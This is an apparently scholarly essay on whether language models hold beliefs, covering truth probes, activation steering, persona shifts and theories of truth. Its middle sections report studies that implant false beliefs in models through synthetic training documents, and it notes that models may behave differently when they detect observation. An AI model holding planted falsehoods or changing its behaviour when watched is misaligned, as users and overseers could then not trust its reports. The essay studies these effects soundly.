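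Imagine a model that plans deliveries and has read that the bridge is open. Researchers find a direction that seems to mark this statement as true, and they push the activations towards falsity. They then ask the model whether the bridge is open, ask it to plan the quickest route across the river, and ask it to mislead a rival firm about the bridge. What it does should depend on what they have changed:

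| What the direction controls | Answer about the bridge | Route | What it tells the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model takes the bridge to be open | "Closed" | Goes another way | "Open" |
| A tendency to label statements false | "Closed" | Uses the bridge | "Closed" |
| A tendency to avoid the bridge | "Open" | Goes another way | "Closed" |

Researchers can't distinguish a belief-like state from a tendency to label statements false if they ask only whether the bridge is open, or from a tendency to avoid the bridge if they look only at the route. The request to mislead is useful because it reverses the usual link between what a system takes to be true and what it says. Even if a system showed the full pattern in the top row, researchers would also have to vary what was at stake to rule out acceptance.

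*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar distinction about emotions in language models. It accepts that a state has effects if steering it systematically changes behaviour, but calls this only a "weak, role-neutral form of use". An emotion such as fear also has coordinated effects on attention, memory and readiness to act. A belief needn't do all of that, but it should affect everything the believer does to which it is relevant.

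Interventions can also mislead when they are too large, because they may produce activations that never occur in normal operation, much as a technician's wire can switch W on without any signal from the sensor. The output will then change, but perhaps only because the model has broken down. Researchers can check for this by pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions. An intervention that doesn't change the output isn't conclusive either, because the model may keep the same information in more than one place and rely on a copy that the researchers didn't alter.

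In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele (2026) studied how models keep what someone believes apart from what is true. Suppose a story says that Anna thinks the ball is blue when it is actually red. A model has to answer "blue" if asked about Anna's belief and "red" if asked about the ball. Steele found something more like a shared slot for the value than separate states for belief and reality, together with a "router" that selects one or the other according to the question.

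He found the part of the activations that carried the answer to questions about belief and swapped it into the computation for questions about reality. This moved the model's answer 87% to 95% of the way toward the swapped-in answer, depending on the model, against a floor of 3%. That part of the activations seemed not to encode whether the answer was somebody's belief or a fact. Interventions on the router mostly affected only the kind of question they came from. The work is a single-author preprint on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so it needs to be replicated.

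If Steele is right, editing the slot could change the model's answer about the real ball, but that wouldn't by itself show that the slot holds the model's belief about the ball, because the same kind of slot also carries Anna's mistake. This is the earlier problem of separating a belief from a supposition with the same content. The difference seems to lie in how the rest of the model uses the value, which an experiment that edits only the value won't reveal.

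### The reasons a model gives

Another way to study functional role is to observe many decisions and infer what guides them, as Freedman and Toni (2026) do in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They start from "superficialism", a view close to dispositionalism, and ask the narrower question of whether the reason a model gives for a choice matches what seems to have driven it.

Researchers gave models pairs of options that differed on four attributes. In one version, the options were drugs, rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. Other versions concerned policies and software. The researchers also varied the order of the attributes and the options,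 and asked each question three times.

For each model, they then fitted a simple statistical rule to its answers on 400 problems. The rule gives each attribute a weight and multiplies it by the difference between the options, with low, medium and high counting as −1, 0 and 1. Here is an invented example, in which positive numbers favour drug A:

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
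|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Low | +2 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| Safety | Medium | High | −1 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Adherence | Low | Low | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Durability | Medium | Low | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | | | +0.7 |

If the rule has no general bias towards the option labelled A, a total of +0.7 means the model will choose A about 67% of the time. Freedman and Toni would call efficacy the driver of the choice because it makes the largest contribution in A's favour, although safety has the larger weight. If the model chose A and its output gave safety as the reason, that reason would be wrong by this measure.

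On 100 new problems for each subject, the rule's prediction matched the model's choice 80.4% of the time, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute that the model named was the driver only about 61% of the time. When asked in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, the model also identified the driver about 61% of the time overall. Still, the models weren't naming attributes at random, because they almost never named an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, when the researchers substituted it for durability.

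Results varied widely around the averages. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, named the driver 85% of the time on policy questions when it could reason before answering. The even smaller GPT-5-nano did so 37% of the time on software questions when it couldn't. Reasoning first improved the match in every subject for three of the four model families. The match got worse for Ministral, but that comparison was between two separately trained versions of the model.

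The 61% figure is hard to judge without a baseline. The driver is the attribute that best supports the choice the rule predicts. In the roughly 20% of cases where the model chose the other option, naming the driver would have meant citing an attribute that counted against its own choice. So a model that always gave a sensible reason would score only about 80%. But often only one or two of the four attributes favour the chosen option, so a model that named one of these at random would often be right by chance.

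Also, the fitted rule is our only evidence of what drove a choice. Freedman and Toni don't claim that it directly reveals how a model decides, and other rules might fit the model's choices about as well. The overall pattern stayed the same when they tried alternatives, and when they removed attributes from some problems or made them equal for both options.

Freedman and Toni use "superficial belief" to mean that the models behave as if they had stable priorities that they can only partly report. These priorities may not be beliefs. A model might give safety a large weight because it believes that safe drugs lead to better outcomes, or just because it cares more about safety. The stated goal of improving outcomes favours the first explanation, if the model was really pursuing that goal. Either way, the result gives reason to doubt that we can learn what a model takes to be true by asking it.

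### Representation without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for representation in language models is much stronger than the case for action. They take five conditions from philosophers' theories and argue that the models satisfy them all. The conditions are that internal states carry information, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process like selection. The condition about reasoning comes closest to requiring that a state play the role of a belief.

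Some of their evidence for it comes from a study of GPT-4 by Musker and Pavlick. When people decide whether something is a mop, they consider both why someone made it and what it is like, but the maker's purpose matters less once they know the object's physical structure. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories in which, for example, someone makes an object from thick cloth and a stick to wipe up a spill. Its judgements followed much the same pattern as people's. Musker and Pavlick themselves were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of such objects, because their only evidence was its answers.

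Researchers looked more directly at the internal steps of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how some of its states led to others. They found that it answered certain questions by combining facts it stored separately. When it wrote rhyming verse, states for a possible rhyme became active before it began the line. A state that supplies a premise for a further conclusion functions more like a belief than one that only changes a TRUE or FALSE label.

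Goldstein and Levinstein find it harder to say whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Its behaviour in games can look like the execution of a plan, which they consider suggestive but not decisive evidence. Cappelen and Dever argue more boldly, and more simply, that language models have beliefs and desires because these models can answer questions and make suggestions.

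The uncertainty about goals also makes it harder to say what a system believes. On success semantics, we couldn't say what W meant until we knew what the robot was trying to do. With people, we can partly avoid this problem by offering a reward that nearly everyone wants. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the usual method, which is to offer someone a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is. Her choice shows which claim she thinks is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that the model would want it.

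### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think researchers should begin with behaviour. They don't reject internal methods, but they argue that these are too fragile to establish whether a state is a belief unless researchers already know how the system behaves in many situations.

They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, which they adjust to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists first studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mainly concern communication, while prey produce much more local signals. When they applied local signals instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism that their earlier experiments would have missed. The experiments on truth directions may have a similar weakness, since they mostly test how models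 label isolated sentences, which is only a small part of what models do.

Friedman and Duede regard the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation is included in its input. A model with fragmented beliefs, which differ from one context to another, might look consistent if researchers test it in only one context.

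Internal evidence about plans can be ambiguous. When Claude had settled on "hat" as the last word of a line, its output often stayed compatible with "cat". The philosopher Williams takes this kind of result to suggest that the model's states lack the commitment of human intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that keeps a good alternative open. The rhyming states alone won't settle who is right. It would help to know what the model does when something blocks its preferred ending.

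This is a convincing argument for studying behaviour as well as activations, but behavioural evidence has weaknesses too. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model's reports about itself are often misleading, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. In these cases, we may need internal evidence most. The fish example also supports both sides, because the scientists learned which signals to apply by watching the fish hunt, but still had to apply them to find the mechanism.

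Recent work is moving towards richer tests. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses interpretability tools to look for a general system that forms beliefs, uses them to select actions and revises them by monitoring itself. Some theorists count such a system as one indicator of consciousness, but the paper doesn't assess consciousness.

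*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single output may reflect only imperfectly, and tests whether a model's outward behaviour is coherent in the way it should be if that quantity were guiding it. The settings include screening patients for chronic kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and playing Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The paper concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do, at least in settings like these.

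An interpretationist might need nothing more, but someone who thinks beliefs are internal states would still want to find the state. In the kidney case, researchers could use a model's decisions to infer the probability of illness it assigns to a patient, and check whether a probe gives a similar figure. They could then shift the probed state towards a higher probability of illness and see whether the model's stated risk, its advice about testing and its explanation to the patient all change to match.

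## Do belief-like states survive changes of role, conversation and training?

Someone who believes that a bridge is open will usually still believe it an hour later, when she is talking to another person about a different subject. If she changes her mind, it is normally because she has learned something about the bridge. Most of the experiments on truth directions used short prompts with no conversation before them, and they don't show whether a state keeps its meaning in a long conversation or after further training.

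Both main theories require belief-like states to be somewhat stable. On the correlation theory, a state that marks true sentences in one conversation and false ones in the next doesn't reliably vary with truth. On the role theory, a state has little of a belief's functional role if it affects only what a model writes about one topic in one kind of exchange.

A reversal can have more than one explanation. Suppose W comes on in the rain before noon, but only in dry weather after noon. If the robot makes as many trips after noon as before, and rain is equally likely at both times, W has no overall correlation with rain. The rest of the robot may have a clock and adjust its response to W, so that it still takes the covered route whenever it rains. The code has then changed, but the robot's view of the weather hasn't. Or the rest of the robot may respond to W as it always did and take the covered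 route on dry afternoons, in which case it gets the weather wrong every afternoon. An engineer who looked only at W couldn't tell which had happened.

### Planting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give language models false beliefs and then tested how deep the beliefs went. They used 24 false claims, and in most experiments they implanted one at a time in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Some claims were plausible (for example, that a golfer had turned down a new league), and others were blatantly false (for example, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square).

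They compared three methods. The first was to put a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation. The second, mechanistic editing, alters the parts of a network associated with a particular fact. For the third, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if from a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

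One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models used this claim or only repeated it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Models trained on documents and models given the persuasive instruction both answered in line with the false claims in most such tests, except when the claims were blatantly false. Mechanistic editing generally failed to make models apply the claim in these tasks.

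The researchers challenged the models in two ways. They told each model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second language model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had received the claim only through an instruction often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, although the researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself.

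This suggests that the document-trained models weren't just pretending. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

The implanted beliefs were not always coherent. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. We could say that the model believed the law only in some contexts, or that it had two conflicting beliefs. Either description fits the behaviour better than simply saying that it believed the law.

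Training on paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones. Citing credible people and institutions in the documents made little difference. So the models seem to have learned from how consistently the claim appeared and in how many settings, rather than from how good the evidence for it looked.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a more recent attempt to get the same depth of belief without separate training for each claim. The models learned to accept whatever appeared in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs gave way to repeated push-back more easily than those implanted by training on documents.

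Implanted facts are a hard case for a simple correlation theory, because the model's new state has never varied with the temperature at which people bake cakes. A defender of the theory can say that the state's content comes from parts such as *cake* and *temperature*, which earlier training connected with the world. Role theorists can point to the oven code instead, and they can easily explain why the state is false.

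### Can a probe detect the difference?

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. In models trained on documents, the probes classified most of the false claims as true and the correct alternatives as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods. The persuasive instruction produced much the same probe results, even though models often abandoned those claims when challenged. A probe's classification at one moment is therefore poor evidence that a model will hold on to a claim.

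They then looked for a direction that would reveal the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and combined these with 20 facts it had already learned. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics at a time and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

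A detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. One probe the researchers examined partly responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages did. The probe also responded to signs of hypothetical scenarios, which is consistent with the model treating some implanted claims as suppositions. We can't yet tell how much each factor contributed to the difference.

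### What a conversation can change

Training changes a model's weights, which stay fixed during a conversation while the activations change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that these changes in activations can be large too. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and looked for a direction in the activations that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions.

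Their first direction began marking false answers as true after a user announced that it was "opposite day" and only two examples of reversed answers followed. It had probably been tracking the answer the model ought to give, which is normally the correct one. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction to examples with and without the opposite-day game, so that it had to mark the correct answer in both.

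They then gave the model two ready-made conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and ended by calling itself a god. The model's answers changed as follows:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
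|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The new direction, too, still marked the correct answers to general questions, but it now marked the incorrect answers to questions on the topic of each conversation. The result was much the same when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. A 12-billion-parameter version of the model showed weaker reversals, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

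The consciousness questions are a doubtful test, because the researchers counted it as a fact that the model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is a better test. General questions stayed the right way round in that conversation, which is evidence against a change of the whole code, like the robot's afternoon reversal of W, and for a change specific to this topic.

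Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role rather than revising its knowledge. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The classification given by the direction switched back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about people living inside the sun had very little effect on the direction. At the end of the chakras conversation, a user told the model that it was being evaluated. The model then criticised its earlier replies, and the direction partly recovered.

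The direction seems better described as tracking what is true according to whoever is speaking than as a belief. A person whose beliefs reversed at every change of speaker would hardly count as having beliefs about the matter. This description would also fit Steele's finding of a shared slot for facts and other people's beliefs.

The experiment covered only a few conversations, and the researchers examined activations after the model had already received a "yes" or "no", so they couldn't show that these states caused its answers. When they steered earlier activations, an intervention that normally increased "yes" answers instead increased "no" answers after the chakras conversation, but not after the conversation about consciousness. Testing the intervention only on short prompts would not have revealed this reversal.

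### Four fictional worlds

If a direction can reverse, we need a way to distinguish a change in what a model takes to be true from a change in how it encodes truth. One approach is to find a direction in the original model and apply it unchanged to copies that have learned different things. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) did this with copies of Qwen3-32B.

The researchers wrote four matched sets of documents about why people use AI assistants, each describing a different fictional world. In the first world, most people want to help others, and in the second, most want to exploit others. In the third, they mainly want to advance their own legitimate goals, and in the fourth, they mainly want to finish the task. Each set contained 12,358 training documents, and all four sets covered the same tasks, people and places. The researchers trained three copies of the model on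 each set.

The truth direction had been fitted to statements about cities and Spanish words, along with their negations, none of which concerned the users of AI. In each trained copy, activations for the claims of its own world lay further towards truth than those for the claims of the other three worlds. As expected, in all 12 copies the negations of the copy's own claims moved towards falsity relative to the negations of the other worlds' claims.

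The direction still separated true from false statements about ordinary facts, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 held-out statements in the trained models. At a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, it typically caught only half of the true ones. But the way the models encoded truth had clearly not reversed, so this is better evidence than the conversation experiments that what the models represented as true had changed.

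The training also affected what the models did. Models from the exploitative world attributed bad intentions to the user in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. In a game where they could send up to $10 to another player, they sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The difference was smaller in a second model, OLMo, which sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device. A belief about what people want would explain this pattern better than a general reluctance to send money.

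The argument still has a gap because nobody shifted the models' activations along the truth direction to see whether their behaviour changed. The training documents also made each world's claims more probable as text. Testing negated claims doesn't fully solve this problem, since a model trained on thousands of documents supporting a claim will also assign its negation a lower probability. Marks and Tegmark's method of testing on sentences where truth and probability diverge would help, but only if the fictional world contains such sentences.

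### Whose state is it?

The cake belief appears in every conversation with the model that learned it, while the chakra belief, if it is one, appears in a single conversation and may disappear when the model changes sides. It may therefore be a mistake to treat both as beliefs of the same thing, "the model".

Belief-like states could belong to at least three things: the trained network, whose weights stay the same from one conversation to the next; a single running conversation; or the character that the model portrays in that conversation. We can also distinguish the network from the machines that run it, which may each handle many conversations or share the work of a single one.

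Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. As *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea, successive computations form a thread because each receives the earlier conversation, and the thread can count as one lasting conversation partner if the persona is consistent enough. Birch rejects this view and compares it to Derek Parfit's view that what matters for a person's survival is a chain of psychological links, such as memories and intentions.

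We can leave that dispute open here. A thread has a belief about the bridge only if information about the bridge keeps guiding its replies, and the text of the conversation can carry that information whether or not anyone survives from one reply to the next.

In a comment on the blog pauldfr, a reader suggests that much of the talk about personas comes from a mistaken search for one set of beliefs that fits the whole model. On this view, beliefs belong to individual agents, each corresponding roughly to a conversation. This explains why two conversations can disagree, but not why every conversation with the cake-trained model starts with the same false belief. To explain that, we have to refer to the network, whose weights can encode what Chalmers calls a standing belief about cakes. Each conversation draws on this belief and may override it.

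In Chalmers's terms, a system "quasi-believes" that p if an appropriate interpretation of its behaviour would treat it as believing that p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief, which leaves open whether any AI system really has beliefs. He thinks a consistent core of behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if the system is inconsistent elsewhere.

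Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that on Chalmers's view the early chatbot ELIZA could have had a quasi-desire to know more about its users, although it seems to differ from a modern language model in kind, not degree. Chalmers could reply, as Dennett would, that ELIZA's simple rules already explain its questions. Congdon also thinks that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether language models have real beliefs and desires. They probably will have to for questions about the models' moral status, but an engineer can predict which route a model will plan without deciding this.

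The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, like the dispositionalists, sets aside hidden architecture, but he counts conscious experience as well as behaviour towards belief. If consciousness is essential to belief, we might know everything about how an AI system would behave and still not know whether it believes anything. The term belief* can stand for the behavioural part alone and leave open whether the system is conscious. Calling a state a belief* or a quasi-belief doesn't settle whether it belongs to the network, the conversation or the character.

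### The flat-earther

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther and then asks whether the earth is flat. The chatbot answers that of course it is. At that moment, a probe classifies "The earth is flat" as false. The theories give different answers about who believes what:

| View | The network | The conversation | The character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The earth is not flat, if the probe is reliable in role-play | The same | No separate state has been found |
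| Role | The earth is not flat, if this guides its work in most conversations | Depends on what guides the other replies | The earth is flat, within the fiction |
| Interpretationist | The earth is not flat, if this best explains its behaviour across conversations | The earth is not flat, and the user wants a performance | The earth is flat |

The correlation theorist has to show that the probe still works while the model is playing a character. Testing it on "Paris is in France" isn't enough, because in the chakras conversation the direction still worked for general facts after it had reversed on chakras. A better test would use other settled facts that the character would deny, such as that satellites orbit the earth. If the probe classified those as false too, it would probably be tracking the character's opinions, and its output on the flat earth would need another explanation.

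A role theorist would look at the rest of the conversation. If the user asks for a flight plan from Sydney to Santiago and the chatbot gives a sensible route over the Pacific, it is relying on a round earth, and "the earth is flat" works like the cricket fan's supposition that it is raining. But if the chatbot rejects that route as impossible and plans around an imaginary wall of ice, "the earth is flat" is playing much of the role of a belief in this conversation, whatever the probe shows. If the user stops the game and asks for a straight answer, and the chatbot immediately says that the earth is round, that favours supposition.

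When a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther, an interpretationist would normally include the request in what needs explaining. The best explanation is then that the chatbot takes the earth to be round and is playing a part, as an actor does. In Chalmers's terms, the conversation has a quasi-belief that the earth is round and a quasi-desire to do what the user asked. Someone who saw only the flat-earther's replies might reasonably interpret them differently, but she would be missing the evidence of the request.

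The character's opinion is the most useful of the three for predicting the chatbot's next line. It hardly matters for deciding whether to use the same network to plan flights tomorrow, because a new conversation will start without the character. Training the network on 40,000 documents about a flat earth would matter for that decision, because the effects of training persist across conversations.

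## How can fallible checks tell us whether a machine state is true?

Suppose the engineer has settled that W means it is raining. Any check she makes on whether W is true today can mislead her, and so can any check on that check. Whether this means that truth is nothing more than passing our checks depends on which theory of truth is correct, and philosophers have four main kinds.

### Four theories of truth

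On the correspondence theory, a claim is true if it matches the way things are. On the coherence theory, it is true if it fits into the right system of mutually supporting beliefs. Deflationists think there is little more to say about truth than the minimal principle we started with, that a state with the content that p is true if and only if p. For them, the word "true" is mainly a convenience that lets the engineer endorse everything in last year's weather log without repeating each entry.

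Pragmatists explain truth through the practice of inquiry, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) describes large differences between them. Charles Sanders Peirce identified the truth with the opinion that investigators would eventually reach. William James connected it with usefulness, at least "in the long run and on the whole". Useful falsehoods are a problem for James. For example, when the pipe burst above the direct route on a dry day, W was false but kept the parcels dry. James could answer that trusting false alarms isn't useful in the long run, but some falsehoods stay useful for a very long time.

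James also wrote that an idea becomes true when events verify it, and John Dewey held that claims are neither true nor false until someone has tested them. On these views, W would not be true on a rainy day if nobody checked the weather, which conflicts with the minimal principle.

Here is what the theories make of W, and of a check that W passes:

| Theory | W is true if | What a passed check provides |
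|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | W matches the weather | Evidence of a match, which can mislead |
| Coherence | "It is raining" belongs to the right system of beliefs | Another belief that supports it, which may itself have to go |
| Pragmatist (Peirce) | Investigators would agree on it if they inquired far enough | A step in the inquiry, possibly in the wrong direction |
| Pragmatist (James) | Believing it works, in the long run | Part of what makes W true |
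| Deflationary | It is raining | Evidence that it is raining |

### Is truth just passing checks?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Richard Kirkham's distinction between saying what it is for a statement to be true and finding a feature by which we can judge whether it is probably true. Someone who argues that truth is passing checks, because checks are all we have, draws a conclusion about what truth is from a premise about how we judge it. A broken thermometer doesn't change the temperature, even though we learn the temperature only from thermometers and other signs.

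In arithmetic, a false claim can pass many checks. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The formula gives 41 for n = 0, 43 for n = 1, and a prime for every other n up to 39. For n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who stopped after the first 40 checks would have found no errors, even though the claim was false all along.

When we talk about truth, we allow that a belief can be justified but false. Richard Rorty, a later pragmatist, accepted that we use the word "true" to caution one another, as in "what you said is justified, but it might not be true", even though he sometimes came close to treating truth as whatever our peers let us get away with saying. That warning would make no sense if being true were the same as being justified by our present checks.

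A pragmatist can reply that we found the exception at n = 40 by making one more check, so perhaps truth is passing every check, however long we go on. *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (Peirce, 1878) takes a view close to this, defining truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". To the objection that this makes reality depend on what people think, Peirce answered that it doesn't depend on what any finite number of people think. Stubbornness might lead everyone to accept some arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. The claim would still be false if another species, investigating properly after we had died out, would come to reject it. So on Peirce's theory, a claim can pass all our checks and still be false.

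Lost facts are a harder problem for Peirce. Suppose nobody recorded whether it rained on the robot's street one morning in 1350, and every trace of the weather has gone. Peirce replied to such cases that nobody can say what a million years of science might discover. People had recently learned what distant stars are made of, which would have seemed impossible a few years earlier. That is a good reason not to call a question hopeless, but it doesn't show that inquiry would answer every question. It either rained that morning or it didn't, whether or not anyone could ever find out.

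If investigators would all eventually agree that it rained, the natural explanation is that it did rain and the rain left evidence. Their agreement then seems to result from the claim's truth rather than being what makes the claim true.

The engineer doesn't have to choose between Peirce, correspondence and deflationism, because all three allow W to pass today's checks and still be false. They are compatible with fallibilism, the view that we can have good reasons for a claim and still be wrong. Fallibilism doesn't imply that all checks are equally bad. Checks fail in different ways, and some failures are easier to detect than others.

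### How different checks fail

The simplest way to check a language model's answers is to compare them with an answer key. FrontierMath is a test of hundreds of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced in June an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

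If the answer key is wrong, a model with the right answer loses the point. As models improve, errors in the key make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If the key is wrong on 5 problems in 100, a perfect model would score 95, and all five of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the key. Correcting the key is also fallible, because the reviewing model and the mathematicians may overlook the same error.

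When there is no answer key, researchers often rely on expert consensus. Experts can agree and be wrong, as most geologists were when they rejected continental drift in the early twentieth century. Counting experts also overstates the evidence if they all learned the claim from the same textbook. Truth probes have a further problem, noted earlier, because they are tested on settled statements, where truth coincides with general acceptance. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to leave out claims like "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins", even though we would very much like to know whether a model represents them as true.

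Checking for internal consistency seems to need no outside authority. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that truths are connected in a fairly simple web that lies don't fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, examines how far a language model could use this web to make up for gaps and errors in its training text. He distinguishes consistency, the absence of contradictions, from coherence, in which truths support one another. In an example he takes from Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid contains a single cross. If we know that the cross is in the middle row but not in that row's right-hand square, we can work out without being told that it isn't in the right-hand column.

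The same connections can expose errors. Queloz describes a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Even if their story is coherent, it is likely to conflict eventually with something the detective has established independently. She needs that independent fact because a complete fiction can be perfectly consistent. When two accounts are equally coherent, Queloz suggests giving special weight to authoritative sources. We also can't tell from a contradiction alone which claim to give up. If W is on and the rain gauge is empty, either could be wrong.

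Queloz adds that a model may write a consistent answer without using the connections between facts to reach it. He thinks current training mostly encourages consistent answers and does little to make models use those connections to correct what they have learned.

His main doubt concerns values. Anyone who believes that New York and San Francisco are each east of the other is mistaken. But kindness may be a reason to praise a friend's dull novel even though honesty is a reason not to. Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, think that both reasons can be genuine and that no common scale settles the conflict. Utilitarians disagree, because they measure everything by a single value. If the pluralists are right, a conflict between a model's states about what someone ought to do is poor evidence that one of them is false.

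*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds that the problem is the networks' design, which makes it hard for them to recombine what they have learned in any subject. Both diagnoses could be correct, because even a better network could not use a system of values to fill gaps if no such system exists.

A rain gauge responds to the weather rather than to anyone's opinion, but a leaf can block it or a roof can shelter it. An engineer can test the gauge against another instrument, though she must eventually trust one she hasn't tested. The result needn't be arbitrary, even so. Peirce mentions that scientists had measured the speed of light in many ways, from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons to the methods of Fizeau and Foucault, and that the results moved closer together as each method improved. Such different methods are unlikely to be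 wrong by the same amount.

A formal proof is a different kind of check, because a computer can verify every step. According to Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), we can trust a theorem prover because the structure of its computation mirrors the structure of valid inference. But a valid proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If a cleaner has just wet the pavement on a sunny morning, the engineer can still prove that it is raining from the premises "the pavement is wet only when it rains" and "the pavement is wet". She may also prove the wrong thing if she mistranslates her question into symbols. Running code has similar limits. A program that tests whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 will run correctly and find no exceptions, but the formula fails at n = 40.

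Later events can also reveal whether a claim was true. Suppose the engineer waits for complaints about wet parcels and counts W as wrong whenever one arrives. The parcels get wet only on the 20 rainy days when W is off. On the 60 days without rain when W is on, the robot makes a needless detour and the parcels arrive dry. She will find 20 mistakes in 1,000 days and put W's accuracy at 98%, when it is 92%. The check misses three quarters of W's mistakes because the detours they cause don't lead to complaints.

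### When the check makes the same mistake

Now suppose the engineer grades W's claims about rain with a pavement sensor that is never wrong about whether the pavement is wet. As a check on rain, the sensor is right on 950 of the 1,000 days and wrong on the 50 days with the cleaner. These errors make W look more accurate than it is. W's claims match the sensor's readings on 960 days, so the engineer will think W is 96% accurate.

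Compare this with another checker that is also right on 95% of days but whose mistakes have nothing to do with W's. It agrees with W when both are right, which has a probability of 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874, or when both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004. The expected agreement is therefore 87.8%:

| | Days with the pavement sensor | Expected days with the independent checker |
|---|---|---|
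| Both right about rain | 915 | 874 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 4 |
| Only W right | 5 | 46 |
| Only the checker right | 35 | 76 |
| Agreement | 960 | 878 |

The two checkers are equally accurate, but W's apparent accuracy differs by more than eight points between them. On 45 mornings, the cleaner causes both W and the pavement sensor to give the wrong result, and the engineer counts each of these mornings as a success.

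If she knows that a checker is right with probability c, and that its errors are independent of W's, she can work back from the rate of agreement, a, to W's real accuracy:

> accuracy = (a − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1)

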